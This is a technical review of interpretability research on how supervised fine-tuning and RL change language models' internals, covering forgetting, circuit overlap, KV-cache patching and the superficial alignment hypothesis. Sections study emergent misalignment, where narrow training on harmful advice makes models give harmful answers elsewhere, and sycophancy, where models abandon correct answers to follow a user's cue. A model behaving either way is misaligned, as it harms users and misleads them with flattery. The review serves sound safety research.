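Li and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). The training sets had 9,900 to 36,000 examples.

Their main measure of change compares each attention head's pattern before and after fine-tuning. At every token $i$, a head's attention weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Li and colleagues took the KL divergence between the old weights $a_i$ and the new weights $b_i$, and averaged it over the tokens of each text and then over all the texts:

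$$\Delta A = \text{mean}_{\text{texts}} \; \text{mean}_{i} \; D_{\text{KL}}(a_i \,\|\, b_i)$$

A layer's attention change is the average change across its heads. The study also probed each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to that layer's activations to check whether they already yield the right answer. Fine-tuning improved these answers mostly in the later layers. The logit lens only detects information in a form the output matrix can read, so a poor score in an early layer doesn't mean the information is missing. CKA doesn't use the output matrix, and it also showed the largest changes late, in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

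To measure each layer's importance, they ran EAP on the fine-tuned models, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and summed those edges' scores by layer. In the corrupted prompts, mask tokens replaced the sentiment words, the answer to the question or the whole English sentence. The 400 edges alone preserved at least 90% of performance.

The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while attention change was spread more evenly. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with causal relevance. They base this on plots of the layers and give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how weak the correlation is.

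Both measures also gave odd results. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average KL divergence was about 7 to 10. A head that had put all its attention on one token would have to cut that token's share to under 1% to reach 7. It seems unlikely that the average head changed this much, since CKA stayed at around 0.7 to 0.9 even in the layers that changed most. Near-zero attention weights may be inflating the KL figure. As for importance, corrupting the 400 chosen edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, but corrupting 400 random edges also cut it by 44% to 67%. In GPT-2 small, 400 edges are only about 1% of the total. Either importance is spread across more edges than the ranking suggests, or activations from heavily masked text disrupt the model wherever they are inserted.

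### Why change and importance can differ

An EAP score depends on the difference between two prompts in one model. Fine-tuning's effect on a component is a difference between two models on one prompt. These can come apart completely. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is the sum of three heads' outputs, each multiplied by a fixed readout weight:

| Head | Output before tuning | Output after | Output after, corrupted prompt | Readout weight | Size of change | Importance | Share of the improvement |
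|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |

The score rises from 9 to 11. Head B changes most, but no later component uses its output. Head C changes one-eighth as much but produces the whole improvement, because later layers amplify its output. Head A is important even though it didn't change, because pretraining had already made it effective.

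Li and colleagues compared the size of change with importance. A model with many heads like A would show a weak match between the two even if every large change were useful. To find out whether the large changes matter, researchers need the last column, which they can estimate by putting the base model's activations $z^{\text{base}}$ in place of the fine-tuned ones. To first order, the resulting effect on the loss $L$ is

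$$(z^{\text{base}} - z^{\text{tuned}})^\top \nabla_z L$$

where the gradient comes from the fine-tuned model. A large difference perpendicular to the gradient has no effect at this order.

The optimiser is one source of changes that do nothing for the new task. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. Leaving out weight decay and small corrections, each step changes the weight by

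$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$. A weight whose gradient is always 0.000001 moves by 99% of $\eta$ at every step. A weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1 hardly moves. How far a weight travels therefore depends more on the consistency of its gradient than on its size. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that reliance on measures such as weight displacement is the main reason earlier studies located forgetting in conflicting places, including early attention layers, lower layers and MLP blocks.

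### Late layers change most but are a poor place to train

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that the last layers change most. They compared the released base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model themselves, the attention weights moved about twice as far in the last layer as in the early ones.

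They then divided the layers into five blocks and trained LoRA weights in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 37.5% when they trained only the second block, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. When they trained only the last block, the 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5%, compared with 19% for LoRA in every layer. They found the same pattern when they divided the 13-billion-weight model into ten blocks and tested how well it recognised toxic text. It scored 47.7% when they trained the fifth block and 38.2% when they trained the last.

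These results show where a limited training budget helps most, but they don't show that the late changes in ordinary SFT are useless. In ordinary SFT, the late layers change along with the middle ones and may have to adapt to their new outputs. Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test by swapping blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to establish which layers matter.

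Their claim that forgetting happens mainly in the top layers has similarly thin support. On one set of prompts, the 13-billion-weight model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) differed little depending on which layers were trained. It was 14.54 after training in the middle layers, 14.65 after training in the last layers and 14.70 after training in all layers.

### Do shared components cause forgetting?

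Li and colleagues also asked whether two tasks that rely on the same components help or hurt each other. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset, tested it on the four datasets from the other two tasks, and compared the loss in performance with the overlap between the two sets of 400 edges. This gave 24 pairs of datasets for each model. Performance on the second task generally fell, and they report that in all four models it fell further when the overlap was higher.

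The paper's list of the 24 pairs supports this only for Qwen2. The Pearson correlation between overlap and damage is about 0.55 for Qwen2, 0.26 for Llama-3.2, −0.06 for GPT-2 small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. With 24 independent pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, but these pairs are not independent, because each dataset appears in several.

In individual cases, overlap didn't reliably predict how training on one task affected another. In Llama-2-7B, Yelp and SQuAD had an overlap of 44.5%, but training on Yelp lowered performance on SQuAD by only 0.6%. SQuAD and Tatoeba had an overlap of only 3.5%, yet training on SQuAD lowered translation performance by 88%. SST-2 and Yelp are similar tasks that shared only 8% of their edges in Llama-2-7B, but training on SST-2 improved performance on Yelp by 89%.

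Some of the damage may not involve the second task's circuit. After training on SST-2, small Llama and Qwen models both lost 99% of their performance on Tatoeba. A model that has learned to answer everything with a sentiment label will probably do so when asked to translate into French, even if it can still translate. This would be the kind of wrapper that Jain and colleagues found, which leaves the old ability intact.

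To test causation, Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest. In all nine combinations they tried, this improved performance on the second task by 2% to 84% over ordinary fine-tuning. They tested only Llama-3.2 and Qwen2, the two models in which the correlation was positive.

Some of the gains appear too large to come only from recovering lost performance. Training Llama-3.2 on question answering had lowered its translation performance by 4% to 13%, depending on the datasets, but freezing the shared components raised it by 46%. If both figures are relative changes, the model translated better than it did before any fine-tuning, so something other than protecting an old ability must have contributed.

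Freezing can also reduce forgetting simply by preventing the model from learning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it didn't, and tested it on other known facts:

| Trained part | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
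| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Freezing the MLP blocks protected old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones, while freezing attention let the model learn but did nothing to stop forgetting. Li and colleagues don't report how well their partly frozen models learned the first task, or compare them with models in which an equal number of random components were frozen. Without these results, the experiment shows that freezing some components helps, but not that the overlap caused the damage.

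Han and colleagues include such controls in their study of forgetting. They trained models on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time. In five settings, freezing the output-matrix weights with the smallest gradients (lowest $\sqrt{v}$) reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without reducing what the model learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the attention and MLP layers reduced forgetting by only 0.4% to 12%. The output matrix has one row per token, and the rows for tokens that don't occur in the Korean text receive a small, steady downward push at every position. Adam turns this push into full-sized steps. The resulting large changes contribute to forgetting but aren't needed to learn from the Korean text.

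Training on Korean text is continued pretraining. When Han and colleagues instead fine-tuned on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models had seen often, the location of the forgetting changed. Freezing the output matrix reduced forgetting by less than 3% in two Pythia models, while freezing the MLP blocks reduced it by 28% and 40%. Freezing the MLP blocks also reduced new learning by 4% to 6%, and by 15% in a Qwen model. In ordinary SFT, new learning and forgetting therefore appear to involve many of the same weights, which makes it difficult to reduce forgetting without limiting new learning.

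### Reinforcement learning and circuit damage

Researchers have often found that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, ICML 2026) investigates why by examining the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions.

They found circuits by learning a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for every attention head. The mask mixes the head's activation on the original prompt with its activation on a counterfactual prompt, in which, for instance, a different molecule appears:

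$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\, a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\, a_h^{\text{counterfactual}}$$

Training adjusts the masks so that the model gives the counterfactual answer while as few heads as possible carry the counterfactual activation. The heads with high mask values form the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues call a head vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

for some margin $\delta$. This differential circuit vulnerability compares the two trained models with each other. A head with values of 0 in the base model, 0 after SFT and 1 after RL would count as vulnerable, although SFT had nothing to damage.

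Their comparison of each circuit with the base model's is more informative:

| | Base | SFT | SFT followed by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Share of base circuit's heads retained | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Retention expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

The last row follows from the size of the circuits. A random choice of 46% of the model's heads would include about 46% of any circuit, or about 137 of the base circuit's heads. SFT retained about 154. Either SFT replaced nearly the whole circuit or the masks vary a lot from one search to the next. Repeating the search in the base model would help distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report doing this.

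RL's advantage of 16 percentage points is larger than the 5 points that circuit size alone would produce. In runs tracked over two epochs, SFT's retention fell from 63.5% to 59.0%, while RL's rose from 69.8% to 72.5%. But the RL run started from the SFT model, so this compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL and can't show what RL would do to the base model directly.

The link to forgetting is weaker still. The circuits are for chemistry questions, which are part of the new task, while the forgetting concerns older abilities such as common-sense reasoning and coding. Damage to the chemistry circuit doesn't explain a loss of coding ability unless coding uses some of the same heads. The paper also gives no scores for these older abilities.

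Rojas Nunez and colleagues checked whether training changed the most important heads most. They measured each head's necessity by how much the answer's log-probability fell when they disrupted the head, and compared this with the change in its mask value. The correlation was −0.125 for SFT ($p = 0.12$) and 0.022 for RL. This fits the weak relation that Li and colleagues report, but the calculation uses signed changes, and absolute changes would give a better test. If the mask values of half the important heads rose by 0.8 and those of the other half fell by 0.8, the signed correlation could be zero even though the important heads had changed most.

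A larger change in a model's outputs does not necessarily mean more internal damage. In one comparison, the RL model's output probabilities had moved further from the base model's than the SFT model's had, but the RL model's circuit shared more heads with the base circuit.

### Heads that recur in misaligned models

Two studies from October 2026 each trace a behaviour created by SFT to particular places in the model. The first is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field starts giving harmful answers in unrelated ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations.

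For each version, they averaged the activations on 50 misaligned answers and subtracted the average for aligned answers to the same prompts, which gave a direction. They then patched one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards this direction. Because the patch replaces a base activation with a fine-tuned one, it measures the effect of the change itself, which the EAP scores of Li and colleagues don't.

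Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one of the 368 candidate heads appearing in all three top fives would be about 1 in 1,000. The rest of the ranking was less consistent, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.60 between models.

Haseeb and Tahir then had each fine-tuned model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the base model's. Another language model judged which answers were misaligned.

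| Training data | Unchanged model | Top five heads from base | Random heads from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the top five, and the answers stayed coherent, so the effect isn't just general disruption. The top five heads account for most of the behaviour in two models but less than half in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, and the confidence interval for the medical model's advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

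The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred misaligned answers. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. All three models shared a base model and optimiser seed, which may have made them more alike. As with any activation patch, the patched outputs also carry changes made by earlier layers.

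### Behaviour carried by the prompt's stored activations

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) located the token positions where fine-tuned behaviour arises. During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values its attention heads computed for every earlier token in a KV cache. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can affect later ones only through this cache. They gave the base model the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa, to test whether the behaviour came from how the model processed the prompt or from how it generated the answer.

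They tested 12 behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA:

| Kind of behaviour | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as misalignment or agreeing with false claims | Often shows it | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities, such as extracting records or converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly doesn't show it | Mostly keeps it |

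Qwen2.5 had a misalignment rate of 7.2% after medical training. The base model's rate was 0%, but it rose to 4.8% when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for the prompt and the answer so far, so an unmodified model can evidently act on these altered activations. This is unsurprising for the conventions, such as writing in German, because the base model can already write German when asked and fine-tuning mainly has to supply the signal to do so. The capabilities seem to need changed weights while the model writes its answer.

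Most of the effect came from a few token positions. When Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one token at a time, the output probabilities jumped at certain tokens in the system prompt, at the formatting markers around the user's message and at the last token of the prompt. Replacing the cache at the user's own words mostly made little difference. The influential tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could encode the behaviour at those positions. For misalignment, the last token of the prompt was especially influential, which is also where Haseeb and Tahir traced their heads. An average over all positions, like the attention measure of Li and colleagues, would dilute a change confined to so few tokens.

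The location of the behaviour also depended on the learning rate and on whether Loos and Eberle used LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it received the base model's cache. At $10^{-4}$, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 86%. With full fine-tuning, it still did so about 60% of the time at only $10^{-5}$, roughly the same as with LoRA at an eight times higher rate. At these settings the fine-tuned cache still transferred the behaviour to the base model, so the prompt's activations and the changed weights could each produce it. With full fine-tuning at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned model nearly always answered in German, but its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. The training examples were the same, but the behaviour now came mostly from the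 weights used during generation.

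## What a few hundred training examples can change

A model should need far fewer examples to learn when to use an ability it already has, such as writing in German, than to learn the ability itself. In 2023, researchers made a version of this argument about chat assistants, but they did not examine the computation inside the models.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning only teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, three-quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended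 to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, but ChatGPT rated its answers no higher. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%, though they tested only ten chats per model.

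Later work confirmed the claim about style but not the claim that a few examples are enough for any ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. They also trained one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and the maths model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. Preference judgments, the main evidence in *LIMA*, can therefore fail to reflect a large difference in ability.

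*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by changing only the last step of the base model, the matrix that turns final activations into logits. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the aligned model on maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The gap shows that alignment tuning also changes something earlier in the network, but that change could still be a stronger use of a mechanism the base model already had.

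The most precise version of the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

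The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of LoRA weights. The hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to reach the target score on many difficult tasks. The three pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Because the target score is part of the definition, a task can need little information to reach 70% and far more to reach 90%. The researchers use this point to respond to the results on reasoning.

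A short program can still cause a large internal change, however. If the program consists of compressed examples and a training loop, its length reflects the size of the examples but not of the weight changes they cause. A model may also use a new circuit to retrieve old knowledge. In the controlled experiments of *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model learned facts in pretraining from text with grammatical cues to which attribute came next. Fine-tuning on some of the subjects taught it to infer the attribute from examples in the prompt instead, and this also worked for the remaining subjects. Fine-tuning had therefore given the model a new way to retrieve facts it already knew. Researchers have to trace the circuit itself to find out whether a few examples activate an existing one.

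### The heads that follow a hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin do this for a simple failure. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue pointing to it. They use four kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer, presented as the model's own
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
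- an earlier example in which the same question has the wrong answer

To find the heads responsible for flips, in which the model switches from the correct option to the cued one, the researchers patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed, then patched the top eight together on flips not used for the ranking. This reversed 69% of flips in Gemma-2-9B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, where the effect is spread over more heads, the top eight reversed only 44%.

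The four kinds of cue largely share these heads. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, intervening on eight heads chosen using three kinds of cue reversed 60% to 98% of the flips on the fourth kind.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin sort the important heads into readers and writers. From the last token, a reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. A writer attends mostly to other tokens, but patching it reverses many flips. The evidence that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers is weak. The researchers tested this only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three randomly chosen heads. Also, a reader may attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it.

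The role of the whole set is similarly ambiguous. A head that outputs the chosen answer, whatever the reason for the choice, would also pass the patching test, because its output on the uncued question contains the right answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used an extra control to separate the two functions, swapping the labels of two options so that the correct letter changed without anyone stating an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered both for this change and for changes caused by a user's opinion. A few earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion, and probes could read the user's suggested answer from these earlier heads but not the correct one.

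The main Llama writer in *Many Biases, One Circuit* is in layer 17, and two other writers are in layer 15, so the set probably mixes heads that carry the cue with heads that select the answer. This may also explain why the set has little effect outside multiple choice. On open questions, patching the set reversed only 7% of flips in Llama, barely more than patching random heads did. By contrast, Chen, Ying and colleagues found that eight of the ten most important early heads for multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten for open questions.

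### Base models follow cues in plain text

Chatbots receive prompts in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Most base models were trained on little text in this format. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared base and tuned models, four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in this format, even without a cue. A model that rarely answers correctly has few correct answers that a cue could change, so it appears to resist cues.

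In plain text, adding a cue made the six base models change 25% to 75% of the answers that both they and their instruct versions had got right without it. The Llama-3.1-8B base model changed 75% and its instruct version 58%. In chat format, the rates were 0% and 48%, which makes it look as if alignment tuning created the behaviour.

The same three researchers and two colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion three months earlier. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models flipped 0.2% to 4% as often as their aligned versions. It also reports that a direction in the activations associated with cues was three to five times stronger after alignment and pointed a different way. The later paper suggests that testing in chat format is one reason for the disagreement. That would explain why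 the base models flipped so much less often, but alignment may still have changed the direction.

### Two hundred examples

If the base model has the heads but doesn't use them in chat format, a little training on the format might be enough to activate them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained the Llama-3.1-8B base with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Each run made two passes through the data, in 50 updates. They compared the results with the SFT stage of Tulu-3, an open assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base on 939,000 examples.

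All the models answered 400 questions in chat format, chosen because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flips on them. Here the caving rate is the share of all cued prompts on which a model chose the cued option, whether or not it knew the right answer. The base model, before fine-tuning, had a caving rate of about 22% on questions of this kind. The ranges in the table cover three samples of general examples and five of code.

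| Training data | Caving rate | Readers' attention on the cued letter | Flips reversed by the eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 general examples | 86–94% | 65–76% | 54–73% |
| 200 code examples | 81–91% | 24–35% | 37–58% |
| 939,000 examples (Tulu-3 SFT) | 80% | 55% | – |

The eight heads in the last column come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned separately, so the researchers didn't select them to fit the new models. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3% of flips after general training and 4% after code training.

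The researchers also trained on 20, 50, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, but they used only one sample of each size, so they could measure how much the choice of examples matters only for the 200-example size. Two hundred is not necessarily the minimum number of examples needed.

The caving rates are inflated because the researchers chose questions on which a related model flips. To check for this, they measured how much the cue raised the probability of the cued option on 383 prompts selected without looking at any model's answers. The increase was 0.47 after 200 general examples, the same as for the full SFT model.

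The small-data models did not become equally good assistants. Without a cue, they answered 48% to 54% of the 400 questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full SFT model. Some of their caving therefore occurred on questions they would have got wrong anyway, but this can't explain most of it. Take the worst case, a model with 48% accuracy and a caving rate of 86%, and suppose it chose the cued option on every question it would have got wrong. It must still have abandoned at least

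$$\frac{0.86 - 0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.71$$

or 71% of its correct answers. The same calculation gives a minimum of 73% for the full SFT model.

The result was less clear in Gemma-2-2b. The official tuned version had a caving rate of 100%. The version trained on 200 examples had a rate of 94%, but it answered only 29% of the questions correctly without a cue.

The results from the code examples show that similar behaviour can come with different internals. Models tuned on them caved at least as often as the full SFT model, but their readers attended to the cued letter about half as often, and the eight heads accounted for fewer of the flips. Even after general training, patching the heads left 27% to 46% of flips in place. Something else must contribute to the remaining flips, perhaps other old heads or something the training added. Searching for heads again in each tuned model would help distinguish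 these possibilities.

The patching result also leaves unclear what the heads do, but it shows that the newly trained models send many of their cued answers through the same heads as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Running the label-swap control on these models would show whether they also use the cue in the same way.

### Where the change happens

Training could have altered the eight heads themselves or the signals that reach them. To test the first possibility, Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the Tulu-3 SFT model. If training had caused cue-following by changing these weights, restoring the old ones should have lowered the caving rate, but it was 81% to 82% afterward, compared with 80% before. Copying the key and value weights that these heads use also made no difference.

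Copying the first 12 of 32 layers in the other direction, from the SFT model into the base, raised the caving rate from 21% to 90% and accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%. The six heads are all in later layers, which still had their base weights. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised the caving rate to 57%. The base model's later layers can therefore follow cues in chat format when they receive suitable activations from the early layers.

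These swaps show that training did not have to build the copied head weights, but they don't show that it left the rest of the mechanism unchanged. The SFT model kept its own MLP blocks and nearly all its other heads when it received the old weights, and any of these may have changed in ways that affect cue-following.

The base model can also start following cues in chat format with no change to its weights. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* had argued that examples in the prompt can replace much of alignment tuning. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested the base model on the same 383 prompts, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns, none about cues, before each question.

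| Llama-3.1-8B model and prompt | Correct without a cue | Increase in the cued option's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 |
| Base, chat format after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 0.14 |
| Base, chat format after the same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 |
| Tulu-3 SFT, chat format | 56% | 0.47 |

The dialogue turns had only part of the effect of training, and only when the text was divided between a user and an assistant. Among 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after either version of the text, it flipped on 46% with the roles and on none without them. On a larger set of questions, patching the three reader heads and three writer heads reversed 53% of the flips that the dialogue turns caused. Patching the readers alone reversed 2%, so nearly all of the effect came from the writers. This is the most direct evidence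 that the heads existed before alignment tuning, because the tests used the base model.

In a third test, the researchers subtracted the base model's average activation at layer 12 from the SFT model's, using only prompts without cues. Adding the resulting direction to the base model's activation at the last token raised its caving rate on 120 questions from 18% to 87%. The SFT model's rate was 78%. A random direction of about the same size had no effect. Accuracy again recovered less than cue-following, reaching 40% compared with the SFT model's 79%.

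The direction seems more specific than a general "assistant mode". The researchers computed a second direction from ordinary prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. It had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first, but raised the caving rate only to 28%. One explanation is that the first direction prepares the model to answer with a letter, and that the model tends to follow cues when it answers. The table fits this explanation, since the base model answers questions and follows cues in plain text but does little of either in chat format.

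Only one of the five claims about what survives fine-tuning therefore fails here, the claim that the heads are used under the same conditions as before. Before training, the heads activate on plain text but mostly not on chat format. After 200 examples, they activate on both. This change would also explain how training can produce a behaviour that doesn't appear in the training examples.

The same behaviour also helps the model when the cue is correct. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin reduced attention to the cue to a tenth of its strength throughout Gemma-2-2b, the extra caving caused by a wrong cue fell by 75%, and the extra accuracy gained from a correct cue fell by 76%. Pretraining may well have favoured heads that use hints in the text because those hints are often right.

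### Strengthening the circuit after SFT

After SFT has made a model follow cues in chat format, later training can change how strongly it follows them. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 both went through DPO and then reinforcement learning after SFT. Reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

To locate this change, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the DPO model and the final model on the same prompt and swapped their attention patterns, but only in the six layers just below the lowest reader. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved each model's sensitivity to a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Swapping random sets of six layers outside the circuit moved it less than 30% of the way.

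The first controls were less clear. In Tulu-3, two random sets of layers that happened to include the main writer's layer moved sensitivity by 63% to 74%, so the change doesn't act only through the six layers. The researchers designed the cleaner controls after seeing this and tested them on the same questions.

Building an assistant from this base model doesn't always produce this increase. On the same questions, a cue raised the probability of the cued option less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in the final Tulu-3-8B, with a difference of 0.15 to 0.16.

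## What changes as training data grows

About 200 examples were enough to make Llama-3.1-8B use its existing attention heads in chat format. The next 2,000 or 20,000 examples might strengthen the same heads, build new connections, or mostly damage abilities the model already had. It is hard to tell which happens because a larger dataset usually changes other things about the training too.

### Four quantities that rise together

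The number of distinct examples, the number of weight updates, the number of times the model sees each example and the variety of the examples all tend to grow together. Simple arithmetic links the first three. With $N$ distinct examples, $E$ passes through the data and $B$ examples per update, the number of updates is

$$U = \frac{N E}{B}$$

With 32 examples per update, four passes over 400 examples take 50 updates, and four passes over 4,000 take 500. If the circuit has changed more in the model trained on 4,000 examples, the cause could be the extra examples or the extra 450 updates.

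Holding the number of updates constant doesn't fully isolate the effect of data volume. For example, two runs might use 400 and 4,000 examples, both with a batch size of 32. If both stop after 50 updates, the larger run has used only 1,600 of its examples. If both continue to 500 updates, the smaller run uses each example 40 times and the larger run uses each only four times. A researcher could change the batch size instead, but that changes how noisy each update is.

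The learning-rate schedule can also make small and large training runs differ. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a warm-up in their arithmetic experiments, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 50 updates. For multiplication and division, this was about half the run. With a tenth of the data, the same settings would give only about 10 updates, and a linear warm-up would never get past a fifth of the intended rate. The circuit would probably change less, but partly because each update would be smaller.

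Variety can change while the other three stay fixed. For example, 4,000 two-digit sums and 4,000 questions on different subjects have the same $N$, but training on them may have very different effects on a model.

### More facts, worse recall

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples directly. They fine-tuned five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to answer factual questions from memory. To measure how well a base model knew each fact, they had it complete the fact in 21 wordings, ten times each. They then sorted the facts into five groups, from those it never got right to those it got right more than 75% of the time, and trained a separate model on each group. The test score is the average accuracy over five matching groups of test questions.

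The Llama-3 models became more accurate as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then levelled off or got worse. The Llama-2 models also got worse beyond some point, but the best training set size varied with the model and settings.

The paper reports that models trained on 1,920 examples do up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. This seems to compare training on 1,920 facts that Llama-3-8B never got right with training on 240 facts that it got right 25% to 50% of the time. When both sets consisted of facts the model never got right, the drop was 8.9 percentage points.

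The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in a related experiment by Ye and colleagues, who also reset some of the fine-tuned weights to their original values. The last two columns give the best accuracy across all the amounts of resetting they tried.

| How often the base model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 240, after resetting | 1,920, after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
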